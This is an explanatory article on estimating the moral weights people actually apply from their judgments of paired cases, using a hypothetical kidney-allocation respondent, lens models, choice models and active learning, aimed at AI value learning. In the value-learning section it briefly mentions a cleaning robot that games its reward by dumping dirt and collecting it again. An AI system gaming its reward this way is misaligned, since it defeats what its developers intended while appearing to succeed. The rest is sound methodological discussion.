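# Inferring the moral weights a person actually applies from their judgments of cases, for AI value learning

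## What a person's operative weights are and why AI developers want them

A person's operative weights are how much each consideration actually counts when that person judges cases. They can differ from the weights the person would state if asked. Since the 1950s, psychologists have estimated such weights by having people judge many cases and fitting a formula to their answers. AI developers now use related methods to work out what a system should aim for on someone's behalf.

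Suppose a respondent, Ruth, says that medical benefit alone should decide who gets a donated kidney. A researcher then shows her pairs of patients who differ in how many years of life they would gain from the transplant, how many children depend on them, and how many years they have waited. Here are four of her answers.

| Case | Patient A | Patient B | Ruth picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | gains 20 years, no children, waited 3 years | gains 15 years, two children, waited 3 years | B |
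| 2 | gains 20 years, no children, waited 5 years | gains 10 years, no children, waited 5 years | A |
| 3 | gains 12 years, no children, waited 6 years | gains 8 years, one child, waited 2 years | B |
| 4 | gains 25 years, no children, waited 2 years | gains 10 years, one child, waited 4 years | A |

Under her own rule, she would choose A every time. But she chooses B in cases 1 and 3, where B has children and would gain only four or five years less than A. In case 4, B would gain fifteen years less, and she chooses A even though B is a parent, so she isn't following a "parents first" rule either.

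Ruth's task resembles those used in real studies. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 30 online participants in one study and 82 in another to choose between pairs of kidney patients. The patients in the first study differed in decades of life gained, child dependants, drinking and past crimes. Those in the second differed in years of life gained, years on the waiting list, elderly dependants, working hours and obesity. The team was interested in AI, where researchers often use this sort of survey to learn the moral views of the people a system affects, so that the system can decide as they would.

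### Terms

A *case judgment* is a person's verdict on one described situation, such as Ruth's choice of B in case 1. A *factor* is a feature of the case that may count for or against an option, and a *weight* is how much a one-unit change in that factor moves the judgment. Suppose Ruth's weights are 0.10 per year of life gained, 0.80 per child and 0.05 per year waited. In case 1, patient A scores 20 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.05 = 2.15, and patient B scores 15 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.80 + 3 × 0.05 = 3.25. B scores higher, which matches Ruth's choice, and the same weights also give her answers in the other three cases.

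The units matter because a weight of 0.10 per year is the same as 1.0 per decade. Doubling all three weights would not change which patient comes out ahead, so it is the ratios between the weights that describe Ruth's priorities. For her, one child counts for as much as eight years of life, and a year of waiting counts for as much as six months of life.

A *principle* is a general statement about what should count and how, such as "medical benefit alone should decide". Ruth's *operative policy* is the combination of factors, weights and rules that best accounts for the judgments she actually makes. One of those rules might be never to give a kidney to anyone who would gain less than a year. *Inferred weights* are a statistician's estimates from her case judgments. Her *stated weights* are the ones she reports when asked directly. If asked to divide 100 points among the three factors, Ruth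 would put all 100 on years gained.

Her *endorsed policy* is the one she accepts after reviewing her own judgments. She may decide that sympathy for the children distorted her judgments in cases 1 and 3. Or she may decide that her principle was too narrow, because a parent's death also harms the children, and then wonder whether eight years of life per child is the right rate. Philosophers call the end point of such revision reflective equilibrium. Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments.

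An elicitor could therefore want to know what predicts Ruth's choices, what she says, or what she would accept on reflection, and each has a different standard of success. A prediction can be tested against her choices in new cases. A record of her stated view is accurate if it reports her words correctly, even if she never acts on them. A policy's fit with her choices or words can't show that she endorses it, because only Ruth can accept or reject it. An AI system that mistook what predicts her choices for what she would endorse, and so copied her choices in cases 1 and 3, would favour parents on her behalf even though she might regard those choices as lapses.

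### The judge as an object of measurement

The statistical side of this work goes back to the American psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who in 1955 borrowed a model of perception from his teacher Egon Brunswik. In Brunswik's *lens model*, a person judges something they cannot observe directly from several cues, none of them fully reliable. The cues sit like a lens between the world and the person. Each cue has some real connection to the truth, and the person gives it some influence on the judgment. The Brunswik Society (2025) holds that a full understanding of judgment requires studying both relationships.

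Hammond applied this to clinicians, drawing on a student project in which ten of them estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from an inkblot test (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*). For each clinician he fitted a regression equation, a weighted sum of the cues with weights chosen to minimize its errors. He built the equations on 39 patients and tested them on the other 39, where their predictions correlated with the clinicians' estimates at a median of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). A formula can evidently predict a person's judgments well even when those judgments are often wrong, since the clinicians' estimates correlated with the patients' IQ scores at a median of only 0.47, or 0.64 when they could also read what the patients had said.

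In a second student project, clinicians judged how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. There was no objective outcome to compare their judgments against, so Hammond could only model the judges and see how far two of them agreed. This approach of modelling only the judge, called the *single-system design*, became the most common use of the lens model and the basis of *policy capturing*, the estimation of a judge's weights by regression on many judged cases. Ruth's case also fits this design, because no later test result will show whether the parent was the right choice. A researcher can learn from the regression that she gives weight to children, but not whether she should.

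Five years after Hammond's paper, Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, set out the method in general form. He wrote a judgment J as A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ, where each X is a piece of information and each A its weight. He also had his judges distribute 100 points over the same pieces of information, and compared the points with "relative weights" calculated from their judgments. The two agreed closely for one judge of intelligence but not for another. Each relative weight is a share of the predictable variation in the judgments, and together they add up to 1. Ruth's weights are per unit, so anyone who compares figures across studies has to check which kind a study gives.

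Hoffman cautioned that a model that fits a person's judgments well may not describe how the person made them. For positive X and Y, X + Y always equals the square root of X² + 2XY + Y², so even perfect prediction would not show which formula a judge was computing, if either. He called such descriptions *paramorphic*, a word from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite share a chemical formula but differ in crystal structure. In the 1960s Hammond had thought clinicians' reasoning was nearly identical to regression, but in 1996 he wrote that he had overemphasised the technique.

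### Principles that people follow without stating them

The philosopher John Rawls had a similar idea before either of them. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he proposed collecting the *considered judgments* of competent people, which are roughly the verdicts they give when they know the facts, have nothing personal at stake, and feel certain. Philosophers would then look for principles that would lead anyone who applied them to the same verdicts, case by case. Rawls called such a set of principles an *explication* and, like Hoffman later, denied that it was a theory of what caused the judgments.

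Rawls required that the judge not reach the verdict by consciously applying the principles under study, since the test would then be circular. If Ruth had decided each case just by checking which number of years was larger, her answers would only have repeated her stated principle. Rawls also excluded hypothetical cases, because he wanted judgments on real conflicts of a kind people know from ordinary life. Ruth's patients are made up, so using them departs from his method. He also wanted judgments on which competent people agree. He presumed that principles fitting all of these judgments would come close to reasonable ones, but that presumption does not extend to a profile of a single person.

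Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, make the stronger claim that moral principles work mostly below awareness. Like John Mikhail and others, they compare moral judgment to grammar. Every speaker of English knows that "Him loves her" is wrong, but few can say why. Hauser and his colleagues distinguish *expressed* knowledge, which a person can put into words, from *operative* knowledge, which guides what the person does. A fielder who runs to the right spot to catch a fly ball has operative knowledge of its path, even if he can't write down the equation. They think earlier psychologists were wrong to study children's moral development through the reasons the children gave.

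Hauser and his co-authors think these principles operate in the mind and come from an inborn moral faculty. An elicitor does not need to assume this. Calling Ruth's policy operative can mean only that it accounts for her judgments, which is all Rawls or Hoffman would claim. This leaves open what happens in her head when she looks at case 3.

### Value learning

A *reward function* is the numerical score for outcomes or actions that developers train or instruct an AI system to maximise. Writing one by hand is difficult. For example, if a cleaning robot earns a point for each bit of dirt it picks up, it scores highest by repeatedly dumping the dirt and picking it up again. Nate Soares called the search for an alternative the value learning problem. In the abstract of his paper (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *New report*, 2015), he warns that a superintelligent machine would act as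 programmed, and that the program could poorly match what people intended. *Value learning* means having the system infer what people value from evidence instead of giving it a fixed objective by hand.

One family of methods, *inverse reinforcement learning*, takes a person's observed behaviour, assumes that they are doing the best they can by their own standards, and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead takes a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out early algorithms for the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The usual example is a good driver, who can demonstrate how to trade speed against safety but would struggle to write down how much weight each gets. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement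 Learning* assumes that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is the form of Ruth's score. Recovering the weights has an advantage over copying the driver's movements, because the weights still apply on a road the driver has never seen.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learning what a value means in a given setting from learning how much it counts for a given person, and treats the second as a set of weights. It also uses preference-based learning, which works from comparisons between two courses of action and so is closer to Ruth's task than watching a driver is. In one simulated test of choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's, the values tended to rise and fall together, which made the weights harder to learn. Written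 cases help with this because the researcher decides which factors go together, but they don't remove the more basic difficulty that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

Organ allocation already uses weights of this kind. The United States ranks lung transplant candidates by a weighted sum of patient attributes, with weights based on stakeholders' answers, and is considering the same for hearts. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) agree that people find it hard to specify beforehand how much each goal matters, and they infer the weights from about 40 comparisons per participant. But they object to questions about individual patients, which in their view confuse means with ends, and ask instead about results of the whole system, such as deaths on the waiting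 list. This is a good objection when designing an allocation policy, since Ruth's choice in case 1 does not show whether she wants a system that gives more organs to parents year after year. It matters less when the aim is to learn how she judges individual cases.

### Why developers use cases as well as written rules

AI companies also write down how their models should behave. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) divided one such document, OpenAI's Model Spec, into 405 rules and searched for conflicts. They confirmed five cases where two rules of equal standing both apply and no response satisfies both. For example, under one rule the model should leave alone any part of a text that the user did not ask it to change, and under another, code meant for use should run. If a user submits code with a syntax error,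 asks for explanatory comments and wants only code back, the model has to break one of these rules.

Xie and colleagues found only five conflicts in 405 rules, but their test was strict, and they excluded any apparent conflict that the document's own worked examples resolved. The written rules therefore already depend on cases to resolve some apparent conflicts.

Even rules that don't conflict can leave the answer open. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that each set two reasonable values against each other and gave them to twelve models. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. On the requests where OpenAI's five models disagreed most with one another, all five failed the company's specification 5.1% of the time, compared with 1.1% for requests picked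 at random. Xie and colleagues point out that such disagreement is only indirect evidence of a vague specification, since models also differ in training and ability. A more direct sign is that the three AI judges who checked compliance agreed with one another only about 70% of the time, though each had the full specification. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), the trade-offs a document leaves open are settled by the annotators who rank a model's answers and by the training algorithm.

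Suppose a hospital gave an AI system two rules, to consider medical benefit and to consider dependants. The rules never contradict each other, but they do not decide case 3. Ruth's answers put limits on how much a child counts for her. In case 3, one child outweighed four extra years of life and four extra years of waiting, so if waiting never counts against a patient, a child is worth more than four years of life to her. In case 4, fifteen extra years of life outweighed one child and two extra years of waiting, so a child is worth less than fifteen. A further pair with equal waiting times, ten years of life apart and with one child on the shorter side, would cut the remaining range roughly in half whichever patient she chose. Each limit rests on a single answer, so if Ruth misread case 4, there is no longer a basis for the upper limit.

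## Choosing the factors and writing the cases

Ruth could not have shown that children count for her if the researcher had left them out of the cases. With only years of life and years of waiting listed, her answers would have fitted her stated rule much better, and nobody would have learned that the rule was incomplete. So before collecting judgments, a researcher has to decide which factors to include, which values and combinations to show, what answers to accept, and how many cases to ask about.

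### Finding the factors

It is best to ask people what matters before showing them a list. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues gave 100 online participants a short description of the kidney waiting list. Each participant named four patient features that an allocation policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories, leaving out features that the American system already used, such as medical compatibility.

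| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health, as affected by behaviour | 53 | 5 |
| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependants | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

The team kept the top three categories because mentions dropped sharply after the third. That was reasonable for a shared algorithm, but a factor's popularity with other people matters little for a profile of one person. That cutoff would have removed dependants, the factor behind two of Ruth's four answers.

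Open questions also have a weakness, because participants mention only what comes to mind. Freedman and colleagues thought that many more participants might have accepted criminal record as a factor if asked about it directly. Their instructions also gave age as an example, which probably led more participants to mention it. The kidney interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) began with open questions and then went through further factors one by one. Even this might not work with Ruth, who says that only medical benefit should count and would probably reject children as a factor if the interviewer read it out. An elicitor who wants to learn her operative policy should therefore include some factors that she rejects.

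Health economists usually build their lists of factors from several sources. Among the studies covered by *Preferences of women for maternal healthcare services in low-income and middle-income countries*, a review of choice experiments, fourteen drew on published literature, twelve on interviews, eight on focus groups and six on experts. For *Designing Artificial Intelligence-Powered Health Care Assistants to Reach Vulnerable Populations*, an eight-person committee of researchers and technology specialists revised and extended a list taken from the literature. Experts can point out facts that a layperson would miss, such as the chance that a patient's body will reject a transplanted kidney, but they have less authority over which factors should count. Freedman and colleagues remark that medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for deciding how much it matters that a patient has small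 children.

Language models can now suggest factors too. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model write reasons for choosing each of the two options in everyday moral dilemmas, then group the reasons into ten dimensions, including moral integrity, social harmony, efficiency and privacy. Participants made 20 choices each. A choice model restricted to these dimensions predicted choices left out of the fitting 8.1 percentage points better than one restricted to ten random directions in the same numerical representation of the text. On dilemmas, the ten dimensions also did better than a stronger comparison, ten directions selected to capture as much variation between the texts as possible. In a separate group, participants could strike out a factor that the model had wrongly credited for a choice, and their corrections improved prediction by another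 4.5 points.

The team did not compare the ten dimensions with a list made by people, but two health studies did make that kind of comparison. Srivastava, Irfan and Sharma, in *Attribute Mining for Discrete Choice Experiments Across Diseases Using Gen-AI*, found that automated text mining recovered most of the core factors that conventional research had identified for three diseases. It also produced extra candidates, some relevant and some noise. Grover, Krebs and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the science of qualitative patient preference assessment using large language models*, had a model extract themes from five focus groups of cancer survivors. Its themes overlapped moderately with those of human analysts (0.46 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the worst of three sets of instructions led it to invent findings. They used Hermes 3, a fairly small open model that they could run on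 their own computers, so the figures probably understate what current models can do. A model's list is still most useful after the person has answered the open question, because it can then add factors without influencing that answer.

### What a missing factor does to the others

Suppose the researcher lists each patient's age but not how many children they have at home. Ruth gives no weight to age itself, but she reasonably assumes that a 35-year-old has on average one more child at home than a 65-year-old. She gives each child a weight of 0.80, so the younger patient gets an extra 0.80. Because that difference is spread over 30 years of age, the researcher will estimate a weight of about −0.027 per year and conclude that Ruth favours the young.

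The general rule for a weighted sum is:

apparent weight of a shown factor = its own weight + (weight of the missing factor × change in the missing factor per unit of the shown one)

In Ruth's case this is 0 + 0.80 × (−1/30). The same thing happens if the cases mention children but the analyst leaves them out of the formula, provided that younger patients in the cases tend to have more children. If a missing factor is unrelated to the others, their weights don't absorb its effect, but the person looks erratic because some answers have no visible reason. In a choice model, all the remaining weights then shrink towards zero, while their ratios stay roughly the same.

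A case can't include every detail, but the researcher can state the facts that participants would otherwise guess. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) asked participants to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in life expectancy and number of dependants, two factors chosen partly because neither implies anything about the other. Participants were also told that both patients were 40 years old, that the transplant would probably succeed, and that the patient who didn't receive the kidney would probably live less than a year. Because these facts were the same for both patients, they couldn't affect which one a participant chose, but they left less room for participants to invent a background.

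### Levels and combinations

Each factor needs a set of values, or *levels*. Freedman and colleagues gave each of their three factors two levels, such as 30 or 70 years old. This makes eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs, few enough to show every participant all of them. But with only two levels, researchers can measure the total effect of going from 30 to 70, not whether each year counts equally or the whole effect occurs at a threshold such as 60. Boerstler and colleagues' second study used four to six levels for each of five factors, which gives 2,880 possible patients and over four million pairs.

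The range of levels matters as much as their number. In their first study, Chan and colleagues always paired a patient with no dependants and 20 years to live against one with four dependants and between 1 and 19 years. If Ruth's weight for a child is 0.80, four children are worth 3.2 to her, as much as 32 years of life, so she would pick the parent in all ten pairs. The researcher would learn only that four children outweigh 19 years. To measure a trade-off, the researcher needs cases on each side of the point where the person switches.

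No one can judge four million pairs, so researchers show people a selection. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) lists two usual ways to choose it. In an *orthogonal* design, the levels of each factor are spread evenly over the levels of every other factor, so that no two factors are correlated. A *D-optimal* design is the selection that would leave the least joint uncertainty about the weights. Boerstler and colleagues drew most of their values at random, which is simpler and removes most of the correlation between factors if there are enough cases.

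If two factors always change together, no number of cases can separate their weights. Suppose that in every pair, the patient with one more child would also gain four more years. Under Ruth's weights, that patient leads by 4 × 0.10 + 0.80 = 1.20. The lead would also be 1.20 for a person who gives 0.30 to each year and nothing to children, and for one who gives 1.20 to each child and nothing to years, so all three would give the same answer in every case. If the factors are strongly but not perfectly correlated, the researcher can estimate the weights but needs more cases. In a regression with two factors and a correlation of 0.9, it takes about five times as many cases to reach the same precision as with uncorrelated factors.

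The policy-capturing tradition grew out of Brunswik's lens model, but Brunswik objected to separating factors like this. He argued for *representative design*, in which psychologists sample situations as carefully as they sample people and keep the real-world connections between cues, because people's judgment is adapted to those connections. His followers have disagreed about how much this matters. Moore and Holbrook called the importance of representative design "questionable" in the subtitle of a 1990 paper, which Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage include among the studies they found in this tradition in *Studies Reviewed in Part II*.

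Realistic cases, which Brunswik favored, have some advantages. Independent draws from Boerstler and colleagues' levels can produce a very morbidly obese patient who will work 50 hours a week after the operation, or one who will gain no years from it. Ruth may not believe in such a patient, and may judge the case as a puzzle. Realistic cases are also closer to those an AI system would face. But if parents in the realistic cases nearly always gain more years, a system trained only on those cases can predict Ruth's judgments well without identifying whether she cares about parenthood or years gained. It will then go wrong when the patient is an older grandparent raising two children. It therefore makes sense to estimate the weights from independently varied cases, leaving out impossible combinations, and to test them on a separate set of realistic cases.

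Wording can reintroduce confounds that the design removed. Two dilemmas written as free prose differ in tone, length and detail as well as in the intended factors, and Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear which difference produced the choice. Most kidney studies avoid this by listing the same factors in the same form for both patients. Small qualifications and the phrasing of the question also matter. Freedman and colleagues specified that a patient's drinking took place before diagnosis, because drinking afterwards would have disqualified the patient. Boerstler and colleagues asked who *should* get the kidney, because a person might give a different answer about whom they would give it to.

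### Choosing the response format

Hammond's clinicians gave estimates, and much early work on consumer preferences used ratings of whole products. According to *From Prompts to Preferences*, that field moved towards choices between options because these are closer to real decisions and fit the standard statistical models directly. A rating gives more information per case because it also shows how strong the person's view is. But people use scales differently, and one person's use of a scale may change during a session. Forced choice avoids this problem but allows only two answers.

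The best-known use of forced choice in moral research is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors to a website saw accidents in which a self-driving car could not save everyone, and chose who should live. The researchers varied nine features of the accidents, including the age, sex and social status of those at risk. According to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, the site collected 40 million decisions. The results seemed to show that people want cars to spare the young over the old, women over men, and the rich over the poor.

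Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this apparent preference for unequal treatment came from the format, which gave visitors no way to answer that the car should treat the two groups equally. In several studies with a revised format that offered this answer, people overwhelmingly wanted equal treatment.

The Moral Machine team replied that nobody had to use age. The two outcomes of each accident differed in at least two respects, so a visitor who thought cars should ignore age could always decide on another basis. If millions had done so, the data would have shown no preference about age, and age would have ranked last of the nine factors. The team granted that visitors could not directly state a preference for equality.

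The reply is right about the statistics. A forced choice can reveal that a factor has no weight, and if Ruth ignored waiting time altogether, her answers would show it. But a person may think that age should not matter and still choose the child every time when forced to decide between two otherwise similar groups. The fitted weight then describes what that person does when forced to choose, which may differ from what they think a car should do. The revised format has its own problem, since people may pick "treat them equally" to avoid a painful choice. That answer is also vague, because it could mean that the car ignores who the people are, stays in its lane, or picks at random.

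A profile of one person usually benefits from a third answer that states what would happen, such as "their claims are equal, so draw lots". If Ruth compares a patient with one child to a childless patient who would gain eight more years, and judges their claims equal, her answer gives her exchange rate almost exactly, while a choice would give only a limit on one side. The elicitor should offer "I can't decide" separately, because hesitation isn't a judgment that two claims are equal. If Ruth asks for lots whenever two patients differ only in age, she may well hold a rule that excludes age, and the elicitor should ask her about it directly.

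### How many cases, and which one next

The number of cases each person judges varies a good deal between studies. In the review of maternal care experiments, each woman judged 8 to 16 cases, 10 on average. That can be enough when researchers pool many people's answers, but a profile of one person has to rest on that person's answers alone. Wojtowicz and colleagues asked for 20 choices in a session of about 14 minutes. Participants in *AllotNet* (2026) work through 27 dilemmas about humanitarian aid in roughly 40 minutes, and Boerstler and colleagues asked for 60 kidney choices per session. Chan and colleagues concluded from pilot tests that people recruited online stay attentive for 20 to 30 pairs and need about three to get used to the task.

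With so few cases available, researchers can use each answer to choose the next question. Computer scientists call this *active learning*. One common method is to choose the question with the highest *expected information gain*, which is the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the person's weights.

Ruth's answers in cases 3 and 4 suggested that she gives being a parent of one child the same weight as gaining between 4 and 15 more years of life. To keep the sums short, suppose that the true figure is 5, 8, 11 or 14 years, all equally likely, and that she gives the answer her weights imply 90% of the time. The next case will set a parent of one child against a childless patient who would gain more years, with everything else equal, and the program has to choose how many more.

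1. For each candidate question, it predicts the answer from everything it believes so far. With a gap of 6 years, three of the four possible figures favour the parent, so the chance that Ruth picks the parent is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.
2. It turns that chance into an amount of uncertainty, measured in bits. A 50–50 prediction has 1 bit and a certain one has 0.
3. It subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew her weights. Here that is always 0.47 bits, because of her 10% error rate.
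4. It asks the question with the largest difference, updates its beliefs, and starts again.

| Extra years for the childless patient | Chance that Ruth picks the parent | Uncertainty about her answer (bits) | Uncertainty if her weights were known (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

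So the program asks about a gap of 10 years. If Ruth picks the childless patient, the chances of 5 and 8 years rise from 25% to 45% each, and those of 11 and 14 years fall to 5% each. The best next gap is then 6 or 7 years.

The gain from a question x is H(y | x, S) − E[H(y | x, w)], where y is the answer, S the answers so far, w the unknown weights, H the uncertainty and E an average over the weights that are still possible. The second term matters more in practice than in this example, because people answer least consistently when the choice is close. If Ruth's earlier answers already show that she finds two patients equally deserving, she is equally likely to pick either one. Both terms are then 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

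Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested whether adaptive questioning works when people depart from the model's assumptions. They simulated respondents with known weights on 3 to 15 factors, asked each one 5 to 50 questions, and checked the estimated weights on 1,000 new comparisons. They compared random questions with two adaptive methods. At each step, the information-gain method asked about whichever of 1,000 randomly drawn pairs was expected to be most informative, while the other method asked about the pair closest to a tie under the current estimated weights. Both adaptive methods beat random questions when the simulated respondents had fixed weights, added them up as the model assumed, and made no errors.

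The researchers then violated these assumptions one at a time. In some runs the respondent's weights changed partway through, for instance so that only one factor counted, or to an entirely new set. With five factors, the information-gain method was again outperforming random questions within about 20 further questions, even after a complete change. With ten factors, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions after the change, and sometimes worse, because they had chosen their earlier questions to suit weights the respondent no longer held.

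Errors in the program's model of the respondent had a similar effect. Some simulated respondents followed if-then rules, some gave one factor more weight when another was present, and some used factors that were not available to the program. As the number of these hidden factors grew, accuracy fell and the advantage of adaptive questions shrank. The effect of noisy answers depended on the kind of noise. The information-gain method still did better if the respondent had fixed weights and made mistakes mainly on close calls, but adaptive questions gave almost no benefit if the weights changed from one question to the next.

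These respondents were all simulated, so they never got tired or annoyed. Adaptive methods tend to select close calls, and a real person who faces thirty in a row may start to answer carelessly or switch to a simple rule. Adaptively chosen cases are also tailored to one model, which makes them less useful if the analyst later wants to try another. For someone like Ruth, with about three factors, a sensible plan is to begin with randomly drawn cases and use adaptive ones only for trade-offs that are still unclear. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to early answers if a person's views may still be settling.

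### Checks to build in before the first session

A design needs some cases that test the others, and the elicitor has to plan them in advance because nobody can add them afterwards.

- Repeat about six cases. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, showed six pairs twice in every session. In the easiest, seven of the eight factors favoured one patient, and in the hardest, four favoured each. Swapping the patients' positions makes a repeat harder to recognise.
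- Include one or two attention checks. Boerstler and colleagues used a patient whose expected gain in life was negative, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues offered two patients without dependants, one with 20 years to live and one with a single year, and excluded 11 of 350 participants for choosing the second. They noted that this might also remove someone who was deliberately choosing at random, so a person who believes in lotteries needs a way to say so.
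- Randomise the order of the cases, the side on which each patient appears and the order in which the factors are listed. Both patients in a pair should have their factors in the same order, or the comparison becomes a reading test.
- Set aside *held-out cases*, which the analyst does not use to estimate the weights, and choose them before seeing any answers. They should not come from the adaptive procedure, which would overrepresent close calls. Two sittings of 30 cases could each contain three cases for practice, six repeated ones, one attention check, six held-out cases and fourteen others for estimating the weights.

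## Estimating weights from choices

Ruth's two sittings gave the researcher a list of patient pairs and her choice in each. A *choice model* turns such a list into weights. It is a formula that takes the factors of two options and gives the probability that the person picks the first. It gives a probability because people don't always answer the same question the same way, and no description lists everything that might sway them.

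### The choice model

Most of the kidney studies use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

ln [P(A) ÷ P(B)] = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + … + wₖ(Aₖ − Bₖ)

P(A) is the probability that Ruth gives the kidney to patient A, and P(B) is the probability that she gives it to patient B, so the two add up to 1. Dividing one by the other gives the odds, and ln is the natural logarithm, which makes the left side the *log-odds* of choosing A. On the right, A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values on the first factor, w₁ is Ruth's weight for that factor, and k is the number of factors. The right side is therefore the difference between the two patients' scores. If S stands for that difference, the probability is

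P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−S))

A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing A, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

If Ruth's weights are 0.10 per year gained and 0.80 per dependant, one dependant is worth eight years. When A would gain ten more years than B, and B has one more dependant than A, the score difference is 10 × 0.10 − 1 × 0.80 = 0.20 in A's favour. Under the model, the chance that she chooses A is then only about 55%, so a single choice of B would be weak evidence against these weights.

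*A step-by-step guide to design, implement, and analyze a discrete choice experiment* (2020) explains where the probability comes from. The value a person puts on an option depends partly on the listed factors and partly on things the researcher can't observe. The person picks the option with the higher total value, so the unobserved part sometimes reverses the order given by the listed factors. The distribution assumed for the unobserved part determines the formula for the probability. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* that a bell curve gives a slightly different model called probit, which in practice makes nearly the same predictions. Both models assume that every extra year counts the same, which is wrong for people who use thresholds.

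### Finding the weights

The usual fitting method, *logistic regression*, finds the weights that make the person's answers most probable. The table illustrates this with three sets of weights and Ruth's first four cases. Each entry is the probability of her answer under one set of weights.

| Case | Ruth's answer | 0.10 per year, 0.80 per child, 0.05 per year waited | 0.10 per year, nothing else | First set doubled |
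| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | B | 75% | 38% | 90% |
| 2 | A | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | B | 55% | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | A | 65% | 82% | 77% |
| All four | | 19% | 9% | 36% |

The bottom row is the product of the four probabilities, called the *likelihood*. Ruth's answers are about twice as probable under the first set of weights as under her stated rule, which counts only years. A computer program compares sets of weights by the logarithm of the likelihood, adjusting the weights until it can't raise the log-likelihood any further. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) notes that the log-likelihood for this model has a single peak, so the program can't get stuck on a lower one. At the peak, the model's predictions match Ruth's answers in total for each factor. For example, if the patients Ruth chose had 12 more dependants in total than the patients she rejected, the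 fitted model also predicts a difference of 12.

The last column shows a problem with short lists. Doubling all the weights raises the likelihood from 19% to 36%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 88%. No set of weights is best, because Ruth never contradicted these weights and larger ones only make the same answers more probable. A program given these four cases would report enormous weights or an error. This usually doesn't happen with several dozen answers, because some close calls go the other way and large weights would make those answers extremely improbable. When it does happen, the analyst can add a penalty for large weights or use information from other people.

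### Scale, range and uncertainty

Doubling Ruth's weights doesn't change which patient ranks higher, but in a choice model the overall size of the weights measures how consistently the person follows them. If Ruth had the same priorities but answered more erratically, her estimated weights might be 0.05 per year and 0.40 per dependant. One dependant would still be worth eight years, but the chance of choosing A in the example above would fall from 55% to 52%. If she answered more consistently, with weights of 0.20 and 1.60, the chance would be 60%.

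Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* shows why the data can't separate priorities from consistency. Each weight appears in the formula only multiplied by a common scale, and many combinations of weight and scale give the same product. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain that this affects comparisons between people, because anyone whose choices depend heavily on things outside the model will have small weights on everything in it. Economists have built models to separate this effect from real differences in taste, but Hess and Train argue that none succeeds.

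So a respondent with a weight of 0.40 per dependant does not necessarily care half as much about dependants as Ruth does. The researcher should compare exchange rates, such as years per dependant. Averaging weights across people causes the same problem. Suppose a second respondent has weights of 0.40 per year and 0.40 per dependant, so that a dependant is worth one year. Averaging these weights with Ruth's gives 0.25 and 0.60, or 2.4 years per dependant. The midpoint between Ruth's eight years and the second respondent's one year is 4.5, but the average of the weights falls below it because the second respondent's weight on years is larger.

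Which factor seems to matter most depends on the range of cases. If the patients gain between 0 and 25 years, years can contribute up to 25 × 0.10 = 2.5 to the score. Dependants, which range from 0 to 2, contribute at most 1.6, so years look more important. If the patients gain at most 10 years, years contribute at most 1.0 and dependants look more important, though Ruth's weights have not changed.

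The estimated weights are also uncertain because the number of answers is limited. Suppose Ruth's weight of 0.80 per dependant has a standard error of 0.30. The 95% interval is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.30, or about 0.21 to 1.39. With the weight on years held fixed at 0.10, a dependant could be worth about 2 to 14 years. An AI system that received only the estimate of 8 years would treat Ruth's view as far more settled than her answers justify.

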